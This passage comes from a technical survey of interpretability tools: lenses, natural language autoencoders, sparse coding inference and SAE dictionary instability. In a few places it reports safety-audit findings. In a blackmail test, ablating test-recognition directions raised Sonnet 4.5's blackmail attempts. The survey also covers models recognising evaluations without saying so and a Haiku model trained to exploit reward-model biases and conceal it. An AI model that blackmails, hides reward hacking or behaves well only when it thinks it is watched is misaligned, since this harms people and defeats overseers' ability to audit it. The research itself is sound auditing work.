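The R-lens doesn't change the model's computation and adds negligible compute. On the token "Jordan" in a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the R-lens gave "basketball" at layer 4, compared with layer 20 for the J-lens. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens never found it at that token. The R-lens showed no improvement on the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters). On nearly all models, removing the R-lens directions for intermediate concepts reduced accuracy on multi-step questions more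 than removing the J-lens directions did. So early layers do contain some content that words can describe.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, address a different source of noise. The J-lens weights every token position in its sample equally, but some positions have very noisy derivatives. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens still uses a single matrix per layer, so the same directions apply to every activation. It also includes the R-lens changes and filters out spurious tokens. In preliminary tests, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens.

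The original method, the J-lens, doesn't seem to work on every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, and using 150 texts instead of 30 hardly helped. This is partly expected, because Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token through most of Sonnet 4.5. But the J-lens also lost a second comparison, which the replication's author thought should favor it. The number of texts is unlikely to be the reason, because on Sonnet 4.5 as few as 10 were enough to beat the logit lens at finding intermediate concepts. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019 and may have fewer such concepts to find.

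### Why the method might work

It is a little surprising that directions for saying words should match the directions a model reasons with. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written by an outside researcher at Anthropic's invitation, offers an explanation.

A model that solves a problem in several steps has to pass intermediate results between layers through the residual stream. Many parts of the model may need the same result. After reading "Michael Jordan", for example, the model looks up facts about him before it is clear which ones will be needed. "Basketball" might help it answer a question about his sport, or predict that a news article will mention a stadium. Storing the concept along one consistent direction is efficient because all these parts can use it, much as programmers give a piece of code a standard interface. In some contexts, the model uses the concept only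 to output the word. The derivative of the "basketball" score will then point roughly along the shared direction, and averaging over many contexts should cancel much of the rest.

The review also explains why derivatives work better than a trained map. A trained map learns what tends to be in the final layer when the model represents basketball, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger much of that later computation.

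On this account, the J-lens only approximates the model's working memory. The reviewer expects it to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there, and thinks these errors do more harm when researchers edit activations than when they only read them. The reviewer therefore rates the J-lens as clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less so for confirming them.

In a safety test that tempts Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of responses in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This may be evidence that the model had behaved well partly because it recognized the test, but the reviewer points out that the edit may simply have kept it from writing these words. A model that can't write that a scenario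 is fake will reason differently from then on. The reviewer still expects some real effect, but found the swaps in multi-step questions more persuasive, since the model writes nothing before its answer in those.

### Descriptions in full sentences

A ranked list of tokens can't show how the concepts relate to each other. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) instead describe an activation in ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced them in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method.

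An NLA consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ(z) of the activation. Training minimizes the average of

‖h − ĥ(z)‖²,

with every activation rescaled to length one. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts it, English takes the place of the dictionary and its code.

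The verbalizer and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer the activations come from. Training directly from these copies was unstable, and the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore used Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize many text fragments. They trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activation at the fragment's last token, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the summary.

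After this start, the two models train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. Because the verbalizer outputs discrete words, it can't be trained the same way, so it learns by reinforcement learning with −‖h − ĥ(z)‖² as the reward. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with better reconstructions more likely. A penalty for moving too far from its earlier writing style helps keep the text readable.

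Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. It was 0.3 to 0.4 when the verbalizer had only learned to imitate summaries of the text, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. These numbers are much higher than the J-lens's 10 percent, but they aren't directly comparable, because the J-lens can only add up a few fixed directions, while the reconstructor is a large network that can infer an activation from a description. Since imitating summaries already gets about halfway to the final score, good reconstruction doesn't show that a description reveals anything about the model beyond the text the model has just read.

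*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) has better evidence that the descriptions add something. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to identify hidden attributes of documents, such as the native language of someone writing in English. It saw either the document itself or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from the document. For almost all of the 32 ways of phrasing the question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the descriptions. Its activations apparently contained information about the writer that it couldn't readily report.

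### What auditors have found with NLAs

NLA descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This case is convincing because the training data confirmed the descriptions.

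They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized tests without saying so. They took descriptions of 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of them indicated that the model thought it was in an evaluation. More than 5 percent of responses were flagged in 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never mentioned being tested. In ordinary coding sessions, 4 percent were flagged. The rate rose or fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from recognizing tests. The rate is therefore useful for comparing evaluations, though it doesn't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

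The hardest test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Researchers had trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents with an NLA could discover the root cause without seeing any of the training data. SAEs did not reliably help. They had atoms for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea of reward model bias that connected them.

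The text that trained this NLA didn't mention the Oxford study, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained information about the study. A description that names the study might come from the verbalizer's weights rather than the activation. A verbalizer built from the model before the alteration could help check this. This seems feasible, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs work on lightly retrained versions of a model with little loss in reconstruction. The choice of layer also matters, since descriptions from an NLA two-thirds of the way through the altered model mentioned specific biases but not reward models, while those from an NLA just before the midpoint mentioned both.

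### Fluent text that isn't true

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model is reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

The training objective helps explain this, because it rewards a description for leading the reconstructor to the right activation, whether or not the description is true. Naming a Korean chronicle, for example, may efficiently convey "Korean", "historical" and "official record" together, and the objective doesn't penalize the verbalizer if the passage is about a different chronicle. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* calls the original method's output mostly confabulated, but in Fraser-Taliente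 and colleagues' own results, most false claims were at least related to the passage.

They suggest some ways to tell which claims to trust. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were true more often than isolated ones. They also deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average, but the results were too noisy to check individual claims.

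All these checks use claims about the text, which a reader can verify. Auditors care more about claims such as "the model suspects a test", which can't be checked against the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* adds that a description can be wrong about the text without being wrong about what the model represents. If a description says that a baking recipe is about dogs, it is wrong about the recipe, but that doesn't entirely rule out that the model was representing dogs.

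The two models could also develop a private code, in which ordinary-looking words carry hidden information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

Editing a description can test whether its content affects the model's output. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit-related words in the description to mouse-related ones. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. At sufficient strength, this changed the rhyme about half the time. In another experiment, the model gave even numbers when asked for odd ones, because its instructions implied a reward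 for even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often. The second result is more informative, because the edit didn't contain the words the model went on to write.

### What words leave out

The J-lens can name only concepts that are single tokens. "Prompt injection", for instance, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to realize that they belong together. If a model's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, there is no direction for "twenty-two". The basis therefore depends partly on the tokenizer's design. The invited review reports that Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and that the J-lens returns these tokens on ambiguous sentences. An English-based model might represent the same thing without a token for it.

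Even when every concept has a token, a list of words doesn't show how the concepts are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe a spider with eight legs or eight spiders with missing legs. NLAs can express such relations, but they don't give each concept a separate strength, as a code does. A description might mention both French and cooking without showing how strongly either is present or what part of the activation each accounts for.

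Other content has a name but isn't in a form the model is ready to output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 text with lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue. It broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have tracked their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout. Numbers did appear when they asked the model how long the lines were. They also found that only a small fraction of SAE atoms aligned with the token directions. The rest were mostly for grammar and low-level bookkeeping.

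So an auditor who finds no suspicious words in a readout has only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behavior could become so well practiced that the model carries it out without representing it in words, as it does when breaking lines.

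## Computing which features are active in one activation

Even with the right dictionary, we still have to work out which features are active in a given activation and how strong each one is. When there are more features than dimensions, an SAE's one-pass encoder can't give the right strengths for every activation, though a slower search often can. We assume for now that the atoms are exactly the network's feature directions, so that we can treat this problem separately from learning the dictionary.

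### Scores and strengths

Take the three directions at 120 degrees again, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2), and suppose that the first two features are active at strength 1. The activation is

a = d₁ + d₂ = (1/2, √3/2).

The activation's inner products with the three directions are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, but the true code is 1, 1, 0. Each active feature lowers the other's score from 1 to 0.5. ReLU correctly turns the −1 into 0 but doesn't change the other two scores. Doubling every score would correct them, but would give the first feature a score of 2 instead of 1 when it is active alone.

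A different encoder vector and bias can't solve the problem either. Consider a unit for the first feature that computes ReLU(w·a + b). Let each feature be either absent or active at strength 1, with at most two active. The unit should return 1 for d₁, d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃. It should return 0 for the other four cases, which are d₂, d₃, d₂ + d₃ and the zero vector. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the first three cases require

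w·d₁ + b = 1,
w·d₁ + w·d₂ + b = 1,
w·d₁ + w·d₃ + b = 1.

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w·d₂ = 0 and w·d₃ = 0. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both d₂ and d₃, so w = 0, and the first equation then gives b = 1. This unit returns 1 for every activation, including the four for which it should return 0.

Detecting whether the first feature is present is easier than measuring its strength. The activation's horizontal coordinate is at least 1/2 in the three cases with the first feature and at most 0 in the other four, so a cut-off at 1/4 separates them. This only works because every strength is 0 or 1. If the first feature has strength 0.1 and the second has strength 1, the horizontal coordinate is −0.4, which is lower than when the second feature is active alone at strength 0.5. If strengths can take any positive value, the activations that contain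 the first feature cover two-thirds of the plane, in every direction less than 120 degrees from d₁. A single unit can't separate this region from the rest because it can only divide the plane along a straight line.

### Solving the three-feature example

A search can use the fact that at most two features are active and no strength is negative. Since d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, all the codes that produce a given activation differ only by adding the same number to all three strengths. For a = d₁ + d₂, the possible codes are

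(1 + t, 1 + t, t).

If t is positive, all three features are active, and if t is negative, the third has a negative strength. Only t = 0 satisfies both conditions, so the code must be 1, 1, 0. The same argument works for every activation in the plane because exactly one of its possible codes has zero as its smallest entry.

Both conditions are necessary here. If strengths could be negative, d₃ at strength −1 would give the same activation using one feature instead of two, so the sparsest code would be wrong.

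The scores in this example contain enough information to find the code. Subtracting the smallest score from all three turns 0.5, 0.5 and −1 into 1.5, 1.5 and 0, and multiplying by 2/3 gives 1, 1 and 0. This works because it compares the scores with each other. In a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, each unit uses only its own score. A TopK encoder compares scores only to decide which to keep, and doesn't correct their values.

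### Why the general problem is hard

For a dictionary D with N atoms, the problem is to find the code z that minimizes

‖a − Dz‖², with at most K non-zero entries in z.

If we knew which atoms to use, ordinary least squares would give their best strengths. The difficulty is choosing the atoms. There are about 3 × 10⁵³ ways to choose 10 from a million, far too many to try. Klindt and colleagues cite a 1995 result by Natarajan that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

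NP-hardness describes the worst case, and the problem is much easier for some dictionaries than for others. Common shortcuts either replace the problem with an easier one or build the code one atom at a time.

### The L1 relaxation

The first shortcut replaces the limit on the number of active atoms with a penalty on their total strength. This gives the classical sparse coding objective, ‖a − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. With D fixed, the objective is convex, so a descent method can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best. In the three-feature example, the codes without negative strengths are (1 + t, 1 + t, t) with t ≥ 0. Their total strength is 2 + 3t, which is smallest at t = 0, the correct code.

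A standard way to minimize the objective is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). When strengths can't be negative, it repeats the update

z ← ReLU(z + ηDᵀ(a − Dz) − ηλ/2),

where η is a step size. The vector a − Dz is the part of the activation that the current code doesn't yet explain. Each pass scores this part against every atom, adds the scores to the code, subtracts a small amount, and sets anything negative to zero.

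If the search starts from an empty code, the first pass computes ReLU(ηDᵀa − ηλ/2). This has the same form as an SAE's encoder, with W = ηDᵀ and a bias of −ηλ/2, so an SAE's encoder does something like only the first pass of this search. For a = d₁ + d₂, with η = 1 and a negligible penalty, the first pass gives strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The second pass raises the two nonzero strengths to 0.75, the third pass raises them to 0.875, and later passes bring them closer to 1.

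The penalty still shrinks the strengths. With a larger λ, the search in this example ends at 1 − λ for both features, which is twice the shrinkage of a feature that is active alone. The shrinkage is larger because the two directions partly cancel, so it takes a lot of total strength to produce a short activation. One can remove the shrinkage by keeping the chosen atoms and refitting their strengths with least squares.

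### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit keeps the limit on the number of atoms and chooses them greedily. In the version that Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, built into an SAE, the steps are as follows:

1. Start with an empty code, and let the residual r be the whole activation.
2. Take the inner product of r with every atom, and choose the atom with the highest score.
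3. Add this score to the chosen atom's strength.
4. Subtract the score times the atom from r.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of steps.

After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, and it never gets longer. For a = d₁ + d₂, d₁ and d₂ tie with scores of 0.5. If we choose d₁, the residual becomes 0.5d₁ + d₂, which scores 0 against d₁ and 0.75 against d₂, so the second step gives d₂ a strength of 0.75. In the next two steps, we choose d₁ and d₂ again, which raises their strengths to 0.875 and about 0.94.

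Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) is a variant that refits the strengths of all chosen atoms by least squares after every step. It gets strengths of exactly 1 and 1 after two steps. A version that chooses the largest score regardless of sign, as Leask and colleagues do in ITDA, would choose d₃ at strength −1. That would leave no residual, so it would stop with the wrong feature.

A greedy algorithm can also go wrong by first choosing a feature that isn't active. Suppose "dog" is (1, 0, 0), "grass" is (0, 1, 0) and "park" is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). An activation with "dog" and "grass" both at strength 1 scores 1 against each of them but 4/3 against "park", so matching pursuit chooses "park" first. It then adds "dog" and "grass" at strengths of only 1/9 and stops, because no atom has a positive score against what remains. If OMP can use three atoms, refitting them reduces the strength of "park" to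 zero, but if it can use only two, it keeps "park". L1 with λ = 0.1 gives 0.85 for "dog", 0.85 for "grass" and 0.15 for "park", and these errors approach zero as λ does. So even with a perfect dictionary, the choice of algorithm can change which feature seems to be the main one.

### How many features can be active

The earlier limit for unrestricted decoders comes from the theory of compressed sensing. With the constant written out, a search can recover K active features out of N if the activation has

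M > C·K log(N/K)

dimensions, where C is a constant that depends on the dictionary and on what counts as success. The logarithm appears because the search has to identify one set of K features out of all the possible sets, and the logarithm of the number of such sets is roughly K log(N/K).

With M = 4,096, a million features and C = 1, the formula allows about 545 active features. This is only a rough estimate, because the true constant may be larger. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of dimensions in simulations and found that recovery began to work when C was around 2. With C = 2, the limit falls to about 246.

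Both figures are well above the 100 active features in the earlier example. That activation therefore contains enough information to identify its active features, even though a cut-off on the scores returned mostly false ones.

The bound makes three assumptions, none of which we can take for granted in a real network.

**The dictionary is suitable.** Two different sparse codes must not produce nearly the same activation. The usual condition is the restricted isometry property, which requires that

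(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some δ below 1 and every z with at most 2K non-zero entries. The number is 2K because the difference between two codes with K active features each can have up to 2K non-zero entries. If the two codes gave the same activation, D would turn their difference into zero, which the left-hand inequality forbids. Random directions have this property with high probability, but learned ones may not. For the earlier "dog" and "puppy" directions, with an inner product of 0.8, the code (1, −1) has a squared length of 2, but the resulting vector has a squared length of only 0.4. This requires δ to be at least 0.8, and guarantees of recovery generally need a much smaller value. The three directions in the plane don't have the property at all, and the search succeeded there only because strengths couldn't be negative.

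**The dictionary is known.** Klindt and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic for neural networks.

**The result assumes little noise.** In its simplest form, it requires a = Dz exactly. A small remainder a − Dz causes only a small error in the code, but the dictionaries researchers have trained on large models leave substantial remainders.

SAEs usually use far fewer atoms than the limit allows. For example, an SAE that O'Neill trained on GPT-2 used about 36 atoms per activation on average. But this number depends on the sparsity settings in training, so it doesn't measure how many features are actually active.

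### The amortization gap

The amortization gap is the difference between the codes an encoder produces and the best sparse codes for the same activations. As *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines it, the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return the best code for every activation.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an SAE with a one-pass encoder can't meet this standard, even when recovery is possible according to compressed sensing. The proof generalizes the argument about the three features. Suppose there are N features in M dimensions, with M smaller than N, and any two features can be active together. Let G = WD, where W is the encoder matrix and D holds the true feature directions. Then Gᵢⱼ is the score of unit i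 when feature j is active alone at strength 1.

- When feature i is active alone at strength 1, unit i must return 1, so Gᵢᵢ = 1.
- When features i and j are both active, unit i gets the score Gᵢᵢ + Gᵢⱼ and must still return 1, so Gᵢⱼ = 0.
- This holds for every pair, so G must be the N-by-N identity matrix, which has rank N.
- But G is the product of a matrix with M columns and a matrix with M rows, so its rank is at most M, which is a contradiction.

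This version of the proof leaves out the bias, but O'Neill and colleagues state that the theorem also holds with one. The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse code. They acknowledge earlier work showing that similar encoders can recover most codes drawn from a suitable random distribution. The theorem therefore proves that there is a gap, but not how large it is on typical activations.

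To measure the gap, they generated 8-dimensional data from 16 features, with 3 features active at a time, and compared the SAE encoder with several stronger methods. Their main metric was the average correlation between each feature's true strengths and the strengths of its best match.

They first trained encoders to predict the true codes directly. An MLP with one wide hidden layer reached a correlation about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder, and the gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When they instead gave every method the true dictionary but not the codes, the MLP scored nearly 10 percent higher than the SAE encoder. The best method started from the SAE's code and optimized it separately for each input.

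In the most realistic test, the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes. Sparse coding recovered the codes more than 10 percent better than the other methods. Sparse coding and the MLP both learned dictionaries about 10 percent better than the SAE's. The advantage of sparse coding was largest where compressed sensing predicts recovery should be possible. It was smaller when some features were much more common than others, which is probably closer to the situation in language models.

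O'Neill and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on activations from GPT-2 Small. They had GPT-4o describe 500 atoms from each method, then tested whether a second copy of GPT-4o could use the descriptions to predict which new examples would activate each atom. The median score was 0.83 out of 1 for the MLP encoder, but only around 0.6 for both the SAE and an iterative search. If better inference were enough to make atoms more interpretable, the iterative search should also have beaten the SAE. The researchers blame poor tuning of the search and have no explanation for the MLP's large lead. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about the amortization gap than for the claim that a stronger encoder doesn't have to make atoms less interpretable.

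### Encoders with several steps

Between a single pass and a full search, one can run a fixed number of steps and train them. Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun introduced this idea in 2010 with Learned ISTA. Rearranging the ISTA update gives

z ← ReLU(ηDᵀa + (I − ηDᵀD)z − ηλ/2).

Through the matrix I − ηDᵀD, the current strength of one atom affects the next value of another. It lowers that value if the two atoms have a positive inner product and raises it if their inner product is negative, as in the three-feature example. Learned ISTA replaces the fixed matrices with trained ones, so that it can use a few steps instead of many. Researchers call this unrolling because each step of the algorithm becomes a layer of a network.

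Costa and colleagues unrolled matching pursuit in the same way to make an SAE called MP-SAE. It has no separate encoder matrix and uses the dictionary for all scoring. Training adjusts the dictionary's atoms through the whole sequence of steps.

One-pass encoders favor dictionaries whose atoms are nearly perpendicular. Suppose that K features are active at strength 1, and that no two atoms have an inner product larger than μ in absolute value. An active feature then scores at least 1 − (K − 1)μ, while an inactive one scores at most Kμ, so a cut-off is certain to separate them only if μ is below 1/(2K − 1). For 10 active features, μ can be at most about 0.05. With a million atoms in 4,096 dimensions, some pair must have an inner product of at least about 0.016 in absolute value, so this argument can't guarantee success for more than 32 active features. If the true features overlap more than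 the bound allows, a one-pass SAE may learn the wrong directions because its encoder couldn't reliably tell which of the right ones were active.

One test of MP-SAE used images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as the vectors to decompose. MP-SAE reconstructed the images better than ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at every sparsity level tested. With 10 active atoms, its reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others leveled off. Its atoms overlapped more than those of the other SAEs across the whole dictionary, but the atoms it chose for any one image overlapped less. Its first steps tended to choose atoms that looked like whole digits, and later steps added pen strokes.

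The companion study *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tested MP-SAE on artificial data where the true features were known. Of the 20 features, 11 were general and nine were more specific, with three specific features under each of three general ones. The ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs merged specific features with the general ones above them. A Matryoshka SAE kept the two levels apart but distorted the relations between features on the same level. MP-SAE recovered both the hierarchy and the relations within each level when features on the same level overlapped slightly or moderately, but not when they overlapped heavily.

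On activations from four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, MP-SAE again gave better reconstructions at similar sparsity. Researchers could also change the number of steps after training, and each extra step improved the reconstruction or left it unchanged. TopK SAEs sometimes got worse when the number of active atoms differed from the number used in training. MP-SAE's flexibility is useful because nobody knows the right number of active atoms for a given activation. However, the study had only preliminary results for language models, and it presents MP-SAE as suited to hierarchical features rather than as a generally better SAE.

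One can also run a search on an existing dictionary. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaced the encoder with OMP for trained dictionaries of 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, which reduced the relative reconstruction error by 15 to 25 percent at the same number of active atoms. OMP also performed better than two other search methods on activations that weren't exactly sparse in the dictionary. The true codes are unknown, so the lower error shows only that the encoder missed better reconstructions. Some of the improvement may come from more accurate strengths rather than a better choice of atoms.

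### When the dictionary is wrong

A better search can't correct errors in the learned directions. Suppose the three learned directions in the plane are all rotated by 30 degrees from the true ones. An activation that contains only the first feature, at strength 1, then lies between two of the learned atoms. The only way to reconstruct it exactly with at most two atoms and no negative strengths is to give these two atoms strengths of about 1.15 and 0.58. The resulting code has two active features, although the activation contains only one.

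Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the learned dictionary was the main problem in their simulations. They generated sparse codes, compressed them into fewer dimensions, and left certain combinations of features out of the training data. They then tested whether each method's codes could be used to detect one of the features in the missing combinations. With the true dictionary, FISTA, a fast version of ISTA, was about 97 percent accurate at every size tested, up to 10,000 features. With dictionaries learned by SAEs, it recovered the features hardly any better than the SAEs' own encoders. Many of the learned atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions.

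Classical dictionary learning, with FISTA computing the codes, did much better than the SAEs on small problems. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, it needed about 1,000 examples to reach a correlation of 0.98 with the true strengths, a level the SAEs didn't reach even with more data. But with 10,000 features, the correlation for classical dictionary learning dropped to about 0.3, so none of the tested methods could learn a large dictionary accurately.

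O'Neill and colleagues got large gains from better inference in tests with the true dictionary or with methods that learned a new one. When they optimized the codes on an SAE's own dictionary, they also found little improvement. Together, the two studies suggest that an encoder does more damage during training, when it affects which atoms the SAE learns, than afterwards. MP-SAE's results fit this explanation, since its encoder and dictionary train together.

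If feature 1 always appears with feature 2 in the training data, an encoder can learn to detect feature 1 partly from feature 2's direction. It will then make mistakes when feature 1 appears with something else. A search that starts from scratch for each activation doesn't learn such shortcuts, although its dictionary still might. Auditors are often interested in unusual combinations, so good average performance on ordinary text could mislead them.

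Barin-Pacela and colleagues couldn't test this on real language models because no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts. They did compare methods on ordinary text classification, using activations from Gemma 2 2B. Classifiers averaged 95.8 percent accuracy with codes from classical dictionary learning, 94.6 percent with codes from a TopK SAE, and 95.6 percent with the raw activations. The search was practical with 16,384 atoms, but classical dictionary learning beat the raw activations by only 0.2 percentage points.

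### Whether better codes are worth the cost

Scoring one activation with 4,096 dimensions against a million atoms takes about 4 billion multiplications. A one-pass encoder does this once, while matching pursuit with 50 steps does it 50 times. Storing the inner products between all pairs of atoms would avoid most of the repeated work, but a million atoms would require a trillion numbers, or about 2 terabytes at two bytes each. The extra computation is a serious problem when training on billions of activations, but negligible when examining a thousand tokens, which takes a single modern GPU seconds.

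It therefore makes sense to screen large amounts of text with a fast encoder and run a search on the activations that look important. If the two codes differ in which features are active, the encoder's code alone is weak evidence. But this approach doesn't fix a dictionary that a poor encoder has distorted, and running a search throughout training takes a lot of compute.

Bricken and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection, that a search might find features the network itself can't read. O'Neill and colleagues reply that activations are the product of many attention and MLP blocks, so one linear map and a cut-off may be too simple to decode them. They also point to the MLP encoder's high interpretability scores. Neither reply fully answers the objection. The first is about how the network produces features rather than how it reads them, and high interpretability scores don't show that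 the network uses the features.

An MLP neuron reads the residual stream much as an SAE unit does. When d₁ and d₂ are both active, a neuron that reads along d₁ receives 0.5, and its output depends on this score rather than on the true strength of 1, so the score is more useful for predicting what the neuron does. But later layers can combine the outputs of many neurons, as an encoder with several layers does, so the network as a whole isn't limited to one pass.

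Theory doesn't settle which features a network uses. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that even the output of a suitable random MLP layer is enough to read off whether both features in each pair are active. Since such a layer has learned nothing, recovering a quantity from an activation isn't evidence that the network uses it. They also point out that a later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its strength accurately.

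Researchers could test the objection by finding activations for which an encoder and a search give different codes, then checking which code better predicts what the later layers do. If the encoder's codes were consistently better, the search would be recovering detail that the network doesn't use. If the search's codes were better, the network would be using more than a single pass to extract features.

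## Instability and systematic errors in learned dictionaries

Better inference can't help much if the dictionary is wrong, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. Researchers can at least retrain the SAE from a different random initialization and see whether the same atoms reappear, but often many of them don't. Other errors recur in every run because they lower the training loss.

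### Correct dictionaries and stable dictionaries

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identifiability. Structural identifiability means that a method recovers the true features. Statistical identifiability means that independent training runs give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the atoms. Measuring structural identifiability requires knowing the true features, but statistical identifiability can be measured by training twice and comparing the results.

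A method that learns a different dictionary on each run can't be reliably correct, because two dictionaries that both match the true features must also match each other. Suppose the atom for "dog" in each of two runs has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the true direction, which puts it within about 18 degrees. The two atoms are then within about 36 degrees of each other, so their similarity is at least 0.80. If it is lower, at least one of the atoms has a similarity below 0.95 with the true direction.

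The argument assumes that the dictionaries have the right number of atoms. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, generated synthetic data from 80 features and trained SAEs with 160 atoms. The 80 best-matching atoms had an average similarity of 0.95 with the true features, but the average similarity between runs, over all 160 atoms, was 0.77. When there are more atoms than features, several atoms can fit the same feature about equally well, and runs differ in which ones they learn. Low similarity between runs for a whole dictionary therefore doesn't mean that every atom is wrong.

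Stability doesn't establish correctness. PCA returns the same components every time, including one halfway between "dog" and "puppy" that matches neither feature. An SAE can also learn the same wrong features repeatedly if its loss favors them, since every run minimizes the same loss.

### Two runs that differ only in the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 atoms and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed for their initial weights.

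The comparison used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each atom in one dictionary with exactly one atom in the other to maximize the average similarity. The algorithm was run once on the atoms and once on the encoder vectors. An atom counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between paired vectors, but only 42 percent of the atoms met it and had the same partner in both matchings. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of the atoms in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For an SAE with 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B, two training runs shared 30 percent of their atoms.

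The unmatched atoms, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, had less accurate descriptions on average, but many were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting when it was active. The atom paired with it in the other run responded to fragments of words, often in non-English text, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10. So a single dictionary probably leaves out interpretable atoms that another run would have found.

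Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They also trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, and their matched atoms had an average similarity of 0.80. This number isn't comparable with 42 percent, because one is an average and the other is the share of atoms that pass a threshold twice. But the choice of metric doesn't fully explain the difference, since about 83 percent of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Song and colleagues' dictionaries were half the size, and Paulo and Belrose had found more overlap in smaller dictionaries. Song and colleagues also used the residual stream rather than MLP output and, for each type of SAE, picked the settings that gave the most stable dictionary. Instability therefore seems to be common with ordinary settings, but researchers can reduce it by tuning for stability.

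The average also combines common and rare atoms, which differed greatly in stability. Atoms active at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the most common ones. This is a problem for auditors, who are often looking for something that rarely happens.

### What the unstable atoms are like

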